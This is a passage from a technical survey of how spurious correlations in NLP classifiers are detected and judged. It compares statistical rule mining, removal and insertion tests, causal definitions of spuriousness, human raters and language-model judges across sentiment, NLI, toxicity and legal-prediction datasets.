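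| Subset | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prompt about personal information, answer with a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 | 86% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% |
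| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 2.8 | 47% |
| Ties | Answer much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 | 84% |

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals in general, but in their full list it applies only to refusals of prompts about personal information. Apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5. The figure of 161 is also less exact than it looks. If exactly 100% of the answers with the pattern were preferred, the odds ratio would be infinite, so the program must have adjusted the counts to get a finite number, unless the 100% is rounded.

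They present several of these results as recovering known biases in reward models. But the known bias is toward longer answers and more formatting, whereas in Focus and Ties the longer answers were rejected more often. RewardBench2 is also a test set, so a rule found in it describes a way to score well on the benchmark, not what any reward model learned in training.

The analysis did not involve a reward model, so the rules are still only correlations. UNMASK's removal test, which found no reliance on strongly correlated words in film reviews, would work here too. One could delete only "I'm sorry" from a refusal and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. If the scores barely differed, they would depend on something other than the apology, perhaps the refusal itself, which may be why people preferred that answer.

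## Why counts and model tests cannot separate spurious from genuine features

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple linear classifier on sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with large weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted toward a positive label, but so did "Spielberg", the name of a director whose films usually get good reviews. On the negative side, "Seagal", an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a larger weight than "failure". A person can see at once which of these words express an opinion, but neither the weights nor any other number calculated from the training data and the model alone can show this.

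### One dataset, two tasks

Suppose "Spielberg" and "excellent" each occur in 200 of the 10,000 reviews in the running example, and for each word, 170 of those 200 reviews are positive. Both words then have a PMI of 0.77 bits, an NPMI of 0.13, an odds ratio of 5.8 and a z-statistic of 9.9. All four scores depend only on counts that are the same for both words, so no threshold can keep one word and discard the other.

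Testing the model helps if it relies on only one of the words. But if it has learned both, inserting either word into neutral contexts might raise the average probability of "positive" to 0.85, and both rules would pass the insertion test.

Even a more sophisticated statistic, perhaps one that also used the surrounding words, could not separate spurious from genuine features by itself. Suppose two companies train classifiers on the same reviews, with the same labels and settings, and so end up with the same model. One wants to know whether a reviewer liked a film, while the other wants to predict from any text about a film, including announcements written before its release, whether audiences will like it. The name "Spielberg" is no evidence of a reviewer's opinion, but a famous director is a good reason to expect a popular film. Any procedure that uses only the data and the model must classify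 "Spielberg" the same way for both companies, so it will be wrong for one of them.

So someone has to describe the task. In most sciences, "spurious" means "not causal". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which rise and fall together because both depend on the moon. For text, the corresponding question is whether the correct label would change if the word did, and only someone who understands the task can answer it. Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in choosing the label. They had people decide which words met this definition.

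Researchers disagree about where to draw the line, and their answers have very different consequences for a list of rules.

### "Amazing" as an artifact

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding problem is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, a sarcastic remark or a metaphor, and would not judge a review by that word alone. The correlation reflects how often reviewers choose the word. A classifier can exploit it without being able to work out what a sentence means, so a dataset meant to test that ability should not reward doing so.

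On this view, the last step of rule mining is easy because every single-word rule that passes the significance test is spurious. "Excellent" goes on the same list as "Spielberg". The length of the list indicates how far the dataset is from a fair test of understanding, but the list is much less useful to an engineer who wants to know which rules will cause trouble in practice. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately, so even their verdict depends on the classifier's purpose.

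Applying the principle also takes some judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and many mined rules concern phrases, which already combine several words. They also make an exception in their own data, in a grammar task where a model decides whether a phrase belongs with the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or with the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). The combination of "have" and "of" is strongly correlated with one answer, but they don't count it as an artifact, because a phrase with "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or unusual sentences. They recognised this exception from their knowledge of English, since its counts look exactly like those of an artifact.

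### Informative words and interchangeable words

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this view treats very different correlations alike. If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive label. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any for whom "amazing" is a negative word. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also keeps the sentiment positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

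A word is informative if the mix of labels among texts that contain it differs from the mix across all texts. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word, with everything else fixed, never changes the correct label. Counting can show whether a word is informative, but not whether the label is invariant to it.

Eisenstein uses a toy language to show that neither property implies the other. Each sentence names a food and then expresses an opinion about it. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, and the two remaining combinations each have a probability of (1 − α)/4. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is therefore

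P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

With α = 0.6 this is 80%, the same as for "this book" in the running example. "Pizza" is informative, but changing it, for example to "sushi", never affects whether the sentence is positive.

For the opposite case, suppose these four sentences are equally common:

- The pizza was delicious. (positive)
- The pizza wasn't disappointing. (positive)
- The pizza was disappointing. (negative)
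- The pizza wasn't delicious. (negative)

"Delicious" occurs in one positive sentence and one negative one, so its PMI is zero and a correlation filter would discard it. But swapping it for "disappointing" reverses the label every time.

Real data are almost never balanced this neatly. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will be informative to some degree, and that being informative is necessary for a spurious correlation but not sufficient. The mined rules are therefore only candidates, and someone has to ask of each one whether the pattern could change without changing the correct label. "Spielberg" could, just as the sentiment of a review should not depend on which actors are in the film, but "excellent" could not.

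Treating "pizza" as a spurious feature and "delicious" as a genuine one has a practical basis. How often people praise pizza can easily differ between two datasets, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "delicious".

The criterion puts negation, the best-known artifact in NLI, in the same class as "delicious", because changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the sentiment as surely as changing the adjective does. Eisenstein notes that treating negation as a special problem requires further justification. The paper argues more broadly that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

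### Features that matter but do not decide

Joshi and colleagues deal with negation by dividing the features that others call spurious into two kinds. They use two probabilities, which in simplified form are:

- Probability of necessity: among texts that have the feature and the label, how often the correct label would change if one replaced the feature.
- Probability of sufficiency: among texts that have neither, how often adding the feature would produce the label.

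The necessity and sufficiency scores described earlier concerned a classifier's predictions. These concern the correct label, so a person usually has to estimate them.

"Spielberg" scores about zero on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to the label. "Not" is necessary in many texts but rarely sufficient. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and deleting "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to another pair will often fail to create a contradiction. Word overlap behaves similarly. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the first sentence makes the pair neutral, but many pairs with high overlap are not entailments.

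Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word. Their distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful for reading a rule list. A model should ignore irrelevant features but use necessary ones together with the rest of the text. Using a necessary feature is a mistake only when the model predicts the label from that feature alone.

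Their experiments suggest that confusing the two kinds of feature harms the model. They added two exclamation marks to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant feature, and used word overlap as a necessary one. For each feature, they trained RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature and the label were independent, then gradually erased the feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy. Erasing overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the pairs they scored, such as those with high overlap and no entailment. An engineer who tried to remove every feature on a rule list would be right to remove the exclamation marks but would make the model worse by removing overlap.

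Balancing the labels had a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues trained a model only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, and it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially the entailed ones. The same experiment with exclamation marks showed no large difference between the groups. Entailments with few shared words may require other knowledge, such as knowing that northern Canada is cold.

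A single rule can be partly genuine and partly spurious. Negation goes with contradiction partly because of its meaning and partly because crowd workers found that negating the premise was a quick way to contradict it. Among Ravuru and Srivastava's held-out MultiNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, 53% were contradictions, about 20 points above chance. The counts can't show how much of that excess would remain without the workers' habit.

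### Correlations worth keeping

If single-word correlations are a problem, one remedy is to balance the dataset until they disappear. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can't remove them all and that removing them all would be undesirable.

Their first argument uses a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that rule, but the same problem returns with longer phrases. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn from the data.

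The other argument is that many imperfect correlations are knowledge. Writers leave most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These defaults sometimes fail, but a reader without them would understand less. On this view, "excellent" → positive is a reasonable default, and tests should check whether the model still predicts positive when the context indicates otherwise.

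Schwartz and Stanovsky give an example of a model that relied on a default despite having too little evidence. They gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell whether the writer was pleased, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three explanation methods each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They don't claim that this one example shows how common the problem is. They suggest that models should be able to abstain or ask for more information in such cases.

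This position makes some rules harder to judge. If Spielberg's films really are popular, one could defend using his name as a default when a review gives no other clue, although Schwartz and Stanovsky don't discuss that case. They make an exception for social bias. A toxicity classifier should not fall back on the mention of a religion or a race, even if comments that mention it are more often toxic, because this would harm the people concerned. A decision about what is acceptable can therefore override a correlation, even one that also holds outside the dataset.

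### Sentiment words and insults

Zhang and colleagues don't separate spurious from genuine rules in DISCO, citing "subjectivity concerns", and their examples include both kinds. They give "the best movie" → positive as an example of a shortcut when they define a rule, and later describe "this film" → negative as spurious. The insertion test can't distinguish the two. Even a perfect reader would find a neutral text more positive with "the best movie" added, so passing the test isn't evidence that a rule is spurious.

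UNMASK's removal test works badly for words that directly express the label, as Ravuru and Srivastava's own results show. The test's edits must leave the correct label unchanged, so if the prediction changes, the model seems to be using something irrelevant. This requirement is sensible for negation, where a plain deletion could change the correct label.

The test confirmed none of the 13 patterns from film reviews (five from SST-2 and eight from IMDb). Nearly all of these were sentiment words such as "superb" and "terrible". On CivilComments, the test confirmed all ten patterns. The pattern with the largest effect was a list of insults including "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by an average of 66.8 points, and RoBERTa's by 65.6. The next largest effect for BERT was 52.1 points, for names of ethnic, religious or racial groups.

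An insult is a reason to call a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is a reason to call a review negative. In a set of Wikipedia comments, "idiot" and "stupid" were the top two words that Wang and Culotta's method classified as genuine, and their human annotators agreed.

The instruction to preserve the label can explain both of UNMASK's results. Suppose a review praises "excellent acting". GPT-4o must remove "excellent" without using a synonym and keep the review positive. It might write that the actors "held my attention to the end". A model that treats this phrase as positive will still predict "positive", even if it relied heavily on "excellent" in the original. IMDb reviews also average 231 words, so other praise often remains. A result near zero therefore doesn't rule out that the model relies on the word.

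"You are an idiot if you believe this" is hard to rewrite without an insult while keeping it equally toxic. "Nobody who thinks clearly would believe this" is hostile but milder. Each of the Wikipedia comments has a toxicity score equal to the share of raters who found it toxic. Suppose an edit lowers that share from 95% to 60%. The label stays the same because most raters still find the comment toxic. But the output of a perfect model, which matches the raters' share, would drop by 35 points. That is far more than the 3 points UNMASK requires, so the test would wrongly classify the model as exploiting a shortcut.

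Removing several patterns together probably increases the effect. On CivilComments, the patterns include insults, frequent use of "you", interjections and the names of groups. If a comment calls someone stupid for belonging to a religion, one edit may remove the insult, the word "you" and the name of the religion. The sentiment lists, by contrast, cover only a few of the many ways to praise or criticise a film.

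The interjection pattern's effect on BERT was 24.3 points when GPT-4o could remove other patterns with it, but the pattern failed the single-pattern test (p = 0.068). The insults passed that test, so joint removal can't account for their whole effect. Ravuru and Srivastava don't report how large the insults' effect was in that test.

Because a probability can't start above 100%, the drop of 66.8 points left the edited comments with an average "toxic" probability of at most 33%, well below the 50% needed for a "toxic" prediction. Yet 49 of the 50 edited CivilComments texts in the human audit kept their original label, although only five of them concerned insults. If the edited comments really were still toxic, BERT missed a good deal of abuse that contains no obvious insult.

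That would be a serious fault, but it wouldn't make "idiot" spurious. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the model would be neglecting other features that matter. The remedy would be more training examples of abuse without insults. Teaching the model to ignore "idiot" could make it worse.

Ravuru and Srivastava give two conflicting explanations for the sentiment result. In their main discussion, they write that sentiment words correlate with the label because those words are what the task measures. In an appendix, they write that the test filtered out correlations that the models "have learned to ignore". But a good model should use the words if they are what the task measures. Under the first explanation, the test should also find nothing for insults.

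Another of their experiments counts against the second explanation. When they erased the directions linked to the eight IMDb patterns from BERT's internal representation, its accuracy on IMDb fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, so the model evidently uses the kind of information these words carry. But they point out that the erasure removed much more information about sentiment than the individual words carry, so it doesn't prove that BERT relies on any particular word.

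Deleting only "excellent" would test more directly whether BERT uses the word. But the deletion might also make the review less positive, in which case a drop in the prediction could be correct. If a removal test allows edits that may change the label, it can reveal that a model relies on a word, but not whether that reliance is a mistake. Requiring edits to preserve the label avoids this problem but can hide reliance on a genuine word.

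### Expected results for four kinds of pattern

The table gives the expected results for a film-review classifier that has learned the first three patterns and ignores the fourth. The removal column is for edits that don't change the correct label, as in UNMASK.

Combining the tests still doesn't separate spurious from genuine features. Removing "Spielberg" from a glowing review may not change the prediction because the rest of the text is enough to classify it as positive, and the name then gives the same test results as "excellent". In toxicity data, "idiot" gives the same results as a planted phrase.

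| Pattern | Correlation with the label | Insertion into neutral text | Removal with the label kept | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrase ("contents gmina cornered hapoel") | Strong | Moves the prediction toward the label | Lowers the prediction, unless the rest of the text is enough | Spurious |
| Director's name ("Spielberg") | Strong | Moves the prediction toward the label | Lowers the prediction, unless the rest of the text is enough | Spurious, if the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion |
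| Sentiment word ("excellent") | Strong | Moves the prediction toward the label | Little change, because the edit expresses the praise in another way | Genuine |
| Correlated word that the model ignores | Strong | No change | No change | Spurious or genuine, depending on the word |

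## Adding outside information to separate spurious from genuine features

"Spielberg" and "excellent" can have the same counts in the training data and the same effect on a trained model, so telling them apart requires outside information. Researchers have tried hand labels for a sample of words, a second dataset, the language model before it was trained on the task, panels of human raters, and another language model as a judge. All of these are substitutes for a full description of the task, and they fail in different ways.

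### Labels for a few hundred words

People can label some of the words as spurious or genuine, and a program can extrapolate to the rest. Wang and Culotta tried this on sentences from film reviews, Kindle book reviews, Wikipedia comments and tweets. For each dataset, annotators labeled between 113 and 264 strongly correlated words.

To extrapolate, the program needs a description of each word that would also make sense for other words. Wang and Culotta get one by looking for sentences that are nearly the same without the word:

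1. Take a sentence that contains the word, and keep only the five words on either side of it.
2. Among sentences that lack the word, find the most similar context, as measured by BERT's internal representations.
3. Subtract the label of the matched sentence from the label of the original, counting positive as 1 and negative as −1.
4. Average the differences over all N sentences that contain the word.

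τ = (1/N) Σ (label of original − label of match)

"It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", came from a negative one, so their labels differ by 2. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" and its match, "it works under the direction of Kevin", both came from positive sentences, so their labels differ by 0. The average difference, τ, would be 1.5 for "refreshing" if three of its four matches were negative, and 0.5 for "Spielberg" if only one of its four were negative.

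The average τ estimates a treatment effect, which is how much the label changes when the word changes and the context stays the same. It is unreliable by itself because the closest context in a small dataset may still be quite different. Wang and Culotta therefore give their word classifier several other numbers, including how similar the matches are, τ for the five closest matches, and the word's weight in the original text classifier. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches affected the word classifier's decisions more than τ did.

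The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the word classifier ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the other dataset for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
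| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

Transfer between datasets reduced performance only slightly on average, though it fell by ten points for the Wikipedia comments. (The paper's text reports a 6% loss for tweets, but its table shows a 6% gain.) All the transfers were between two sentiment datasets or two toxicity datasets, so the results don't show that labels for one task would help with another.

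These scores are good enough for sorting a list of words but not for deciding whether an individual word is spurious. At an AUC of 0.74, when the classifier compares a spurious word with a genuine one, it ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Wang and Culotta trace many errors to genuine words that are too rare to have close matches. In the Wikipedia comments, for example, the classifier wrongly ranked "parasites" among the five most spurious words.

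They also removed words from the text classifiers in order of predicted spuriousness. This improved performance on sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, by up to 20% for film and 30% for Kindle. Performance fell by about 20% on sentences where the spurious word pointed to the right label. Those sentences are more common, so overall performance fell gradually.

Classifiers restricted to a ready-made dictionary of about 7,800 sentiment words did worse than those that used the word classifier. The dictionary didn't include "typo", although typos are a legitimate reason to give a Kindle book a lower rating.

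### A second dataset

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) avoid hand labels by assuming that genuine words matter across different domains of the same task. For example, "terrible" should influence a sentiment classifier on both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" only on film reviews.

One program ranks words by how much attention a BERT classifier pays to them, ranks them again on a second dataset, and flags the words whose importance drops most as possible shortcuts. It then replaces each flagged word with synonyms and keeps the flag only if the classifier's accuracy changes enough. In one kitchen-product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

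Three crowd workers judged whether each flagged word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the workers considered spurious.

| Dataset | Compared with | Important words, no filter | After the comparison | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | Yelp | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | SST-2 | 18% | 30% | 56% |
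| Amazon kitchen products | Amazon electronics | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with a second dataset worked perfectly for kitchen products, where the list consists largely of utensils and brand names such as Pyrex. For SST-2 it raised the number of spurious words only from one in 50 to two in 50. Wang and colleagues explain that genuine words can also be specific to one subject, as "delicious" is to restaurant reviews and "ambitious" is to film reviews. Most of the gain on SST-2 came from the synonym test, which uses a thesaurus and similar resources instead of the second dataset.

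They also tested the program on data with a known shortcut. Earlier researchers had removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians from a set of biographies, so that gender predicted the profession. The program's top 50 flagged words included nine of the 12 gendered words on those researchers' list.

Comparing two datasets can't expose an artifact that both contain. Ravuru and Srivastava object that shared artifacts are common, because datasets often use the same annotator instructions. For example, crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI in the same way, so comparing them would make the best-known artifact in NLI look genuine. Using a dataset from a very different source reduces this risk, but more genuine words then fail to carry over.

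### Grading the harm on new data

A second dataset can also show how much harm a rule does. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, look for rules that work on the original data but mislead the model on new data, which is how Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut. They do not ask whether a reader would call these rules spurious.

To find a rule, their program hides the words of a text one at a time, starting with the least important, until the prediction changes. The words still visible just before the change form the pattern. A rule then counts as a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

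- In new texts that contain the pattern, the model predicts the rule's label more than half the time.
- In the original data, more than 70% of such predictions are correct.
- The model's F1 on new texts with the pattern is more than 5 points below its F1 on all the new texts.

They used RoBERTa models trained on tweet sentiment and on MultiNLI. The new data were Amazon reviews and ANLI, a set of NLI pairs designed to be hard for models.

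| Rule | Model predicts the label, new data | Such predictions correct, original data | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in hypothesis → contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "never" in hypothesis → contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| "soon" in hypothesis → neutral | 64.1% | 100% | −6.5 |
| "worst" → negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Excellent" → positive | 96.2% | 100% | −7.2 |

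An engineer could use the last column to decide what to fix first, and "not" would come well before "never". The rule for "soon" also seems to be new to the literature. But the list includes "worst" and "Excellent", which almost anyone would call genuine, as Haraguchi and colleagues accept. Amazon reviews with a neutral rating often mix praise and complaint, and the model seems to rely on one strong word and ignore the rest. Joshi and colleagues would call such a word necessary but not sufficient. The model should learn to weigh "worst" against other words but to ignore "Spielberg", and the F1 column can't show which of these remedies a rule needs.

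The grades also depend on the choice of new data. Pairs designed to make models fail may be hard for reasons unrelated to the word "not". ANLI may also not have been new to the NLI model, because some of its pairs may have been in the model's training data. The model had an F1 of 77.8 on ANLI, while a RoBERTa model that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on MultiNLI, with a correction for bias, scored only 27–32% on ANLI's test pairs.

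### The model before fine-tuning

Most text classifiers start as a general language model that developers fine-tune on labelled texts. The general model was not trained on the task's labels, so it can serve as a record of what words meant before fine-tuning. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares the general model with the fine-tuned one.

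In a language model, words with related uses have similar representations. The researchers selected Amazon reviews in which "book" appeared with positive ratings and "movie" with negative ones, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted". The neighbours of "book" changed from words like "store" and "library" to words like "perfect" and "remarkable".

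Their spurious score measures this shift by running a word's 100 nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning through the classifier and calculating the change in average predicted probability. "Movie" scored 67.4, while "film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03. When they trained on a random sample of reviews instead, "movie" scored 0.09.

The same thing happens without any planting. In SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" changed from similar names, such as "goldberg", to "exquisite" and "remarkable".

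Human annotators judged 53% of the 50 highest-scoring words in SST-2 spurious, compared with the 32% that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two groups of annotators answered differently worded questions. Precision is also a weak measure here, because most words in any vocabulary have nothing to do with sentiment. A program that picked words at random would score very well on the annotators' question while finding nothing the classifier uses.

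The method assumes that the general model is free of the bias in question, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't detect bias from pre-training. One of their own examples is likely such a case, because the neighbours of "black" already included "racist" before any training on toxic comments. The score measures only change, so it would understate an association that was there from the start.

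The score could also flag genuine words that take on a special meaning in the task. For example, "typo" is a neutral technical term in most writing, but a classifier trained on Kindle reviews should move it closer to other complaints. The score would count that shift as a sign of spuriousness.

### Human raters

The comparison with a second dataset and the neighbourhood analysis both relied on people to check the flagged words, and people may disagree. Zhang and colleagues showed DISCO's rules to four machine learning developers, who independently marked whether each was a "wrong reason" for a prediction. A rule counted as a wrong reason if it made no sense to them (one pattern was a question mark and a blank) or was implausible for the task, such as "in its" predicting a positive label.

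Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the rules. Pₑ is the share that would agree if everyone answered at random with the same overall mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

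Agreement was complete on MultiRC. On CLIMATE-FEVER, kappa was at least 0.54 for the rules from BERT and SBERT. Kappa was −0.041 for the rules from an LSTM trained on SST-2.

The SST-2 kappa is hard to interpret because raters can agree on most rules and still get a kappa near zero. Suppose four raters judge ten rules. All four call eight of the rules wrong, and three of the four call each of the other two wrong. Four raters make six pairs, and in a three-to-one split three of the six agree, so the observed agreement is P = (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.90. Of the 40 answers, 38 are "wrong", so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05, although the raters agreed 90% of the time. Four raters tossing coins would also get a kappa near zero. Zhang and colleagues don't report the raw percentages, so the SST-2 result could reflect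 real disagreement or a list on which nearly every rule got the same answer.

They attribute it to very short patterns, such as "n't" → negative. A rater who thinks of "doesn't work" may find the rule sensible, while one who thinks of "you won't be bored" may not. Researchers also disagree about whether "spurious" covers features like negation, which affect the sentiment of a sentence but don't determine it. The annotators in the neighbourhood study faced the same difficulty and classed "not" as spurious for film reviews.

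The complete agreement on MultiRC is less impressive because the patterns there include strings of punctuation, which are clearly not valid reasons for a label.

Annotators can agree closely on single words with an obvious meaning. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on about 96% of words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. Given the mix of answers for the film reviews, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9.

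People can also separate spurious from genuine features well when the task is clear and the unwanted feature is easy to recognise. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a classifier that relied on gender to predict a person's profession. After reading descriptions of 67 internal features that the classifier used, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Switching off those 55 worked as well as switching off the 55 identified by a test that used known gender labels.

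People who recognise that a model is using a wrong reason may not act on it, as an early study with images showed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions, and heat maps of the areas that influenced those predictions, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the company should sell the model.

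For a model that relied on the background, the median ratings with three kinds of heat map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the model. Across the faulty models, participants judged them mainly by whether their predictions were right. A model with a shortcut gets most ordinary predictions right, so it passes that check. With a written rule, the reader at least has to consider one specific reason, but the study didn't test rules.

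### A language model as judge

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a list of 5,000 rules, which is too many for four developers to read, though they can read 154. The study aimed to predict whether the claimant won in each of 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims. The classifier received a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, but the summaries came from judgments written after the decision, so a phrase like "respondents failed to" can give away the result.

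The language model DeepSeek sorted the classifier's 5,000 three-word phrases into explicit leaks, implicit leaks and harmless phrases, without access to the outcomes or the classifier's weights. It flagged 200 phrases, or 4%.

A law professor and a law PhD candidate then each judged 30 of the phrases, ten from each category, without knowing DeepSeek's answers. The two experts agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Agreement of 53% on a yes-or-no question may be no better than chance, although the margin of error with 30 phrases is about 18 points either way.

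The sample also provides little evidence about leaks that DeepSeek missed, because only ten of the sampled phrases came from the 4,800 it labeled harmless. If it had mislabeled one of those ten, the same error rate across all 4,800 would mean about 480 missed leaks, more than twice as many as it found.

Watson and colleagues argue that the list only has to contain plenty of real leaks for their experiments to work. They report four results for the same type of classifier, using macro F1:

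| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged phrases hidden at test time | 60.9 |
| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |
| Trained on the 200 flagged phrases only | 56.1 |

Legal experts given the same summaries scored about 51. Watson and colleagues conclude that a classifier can score well using leaks alone, and nearly as well without them.

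Both conclusions depend on DeepSeek having sorted the phrases correctly. One flagged phrase with a large weight, "unauthorised deduction from", sounds like the start of "unauthorised deduction from wages", which is a type of claim. A claimant knows the type of claim before any hearing, so the phrase would be a genuine feature. If the 200 phrases include many like it, part of the 56.1 is legitimate. If DeepSeek missed many leaks, the retrained classifier may still be using them. Removing 200 randomly chosen phrases for comparison would have made the results easier to interpret.

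Interpretability researchers have tried the same substitution. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the profession experiment by having a language model decide which internal features are unrelated to the task. *SAEBench* (2025) does not use a language model for this step, citing its cost and possible biases. It instead selects features by their measured effect on a classifier trained to predict the unwanted attribute, which requires knowing that attribute in advance.

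A model's agreement with people on a task's labels is not evidence that it has good judgement about shortcuts. Qwen3-32B, which checks edited texts in UNMASK, matched the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 NLI pairs. That is a respectable score, since the pairs were chosen because people disagree about them, but labelling a pair is a different skill from deciding whether a word is a legitimate reason for the label.

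The wording of the question also matters. Ravuru and Srivastava asked a language model for patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the classification, and it proposed sentiment adjectives and insults. Taken literally, the answer was correct, because no particular word is logically necessary. A review can be positive without the word "excellent", for example.

### Choosing a source

| Source | Most useful when | Goes wrong when |
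|---|---|---|
| Labels for a sample of words | The list has hundreds of single words | A word is too rare to have close matches |
| Comparison with a second dataset | Other people collected it in another way for the same task | Both datasets share an artifact, or a genuine word belongs to one subject |
| Grading harm on new data | The classifier is about to move to a known new setting | The new texts are harder for other reasons |
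| The model before fine-tuning | No second dataset exists | Pre-training taught the association, or the task gives a word a special meaning |
| Human raters | The list is short enough to read | Patterns are very short, or raters have different tasks in mind |
| A language model as judge | The list has thousands of patterns | The distinction takes expertise, or the instructions are loose |

Combining two of these sources helps only if they fail for different reasons, though even then both can accept the same spurious rule. In NLI, a second dataset might accept negation because it contains the same artifact, and a language model might accept it because negation is obviously connected with contradiction. For a long list of rules, it makes sense to rank them automatically and have people judge the top of the ranking and a random sample of the rest. If experts checked a random 300 of the 4,800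 phrases that DeepSeek passed and found no leaks, then probably less than 1% of the phrases, or at most about 48, would be leaks.

Whichever source of outside information a team uses, it should write down the intended task before anyone rates a rule. Otherwise each rater fills in the details differently, and a rater who has already read the rule "Spielberg" → positive may adjust the task to fit it. The description should cover what the label means, what information the classifier will have once deployed, where the texts will come from, and which features the classifier must not use even if they predict the label.

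For the film reviews, the description might state that the label records whether the reviewer liked the film, that only the reviewer's opinions count as evidence, and that the classifier will also run on other sites. This makes "Spielberg" and "this book" spurious. For the tribunal, the description would state that the classifier may use only what the parties know before the hearing. "Respondents failed to" is then a leak if it reports a finding, but the type of claim is not a leak.

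Raters also need more than one question. "Is this a wrong reason?" forces a single answer for "n't", which is neither irrelevant nor decisive. Two narrower questions would separate the cases:

- If this pattern changed and everything else stayed the same, could the correct label change?
- Is this pattern usually enough to settle the label by itself?

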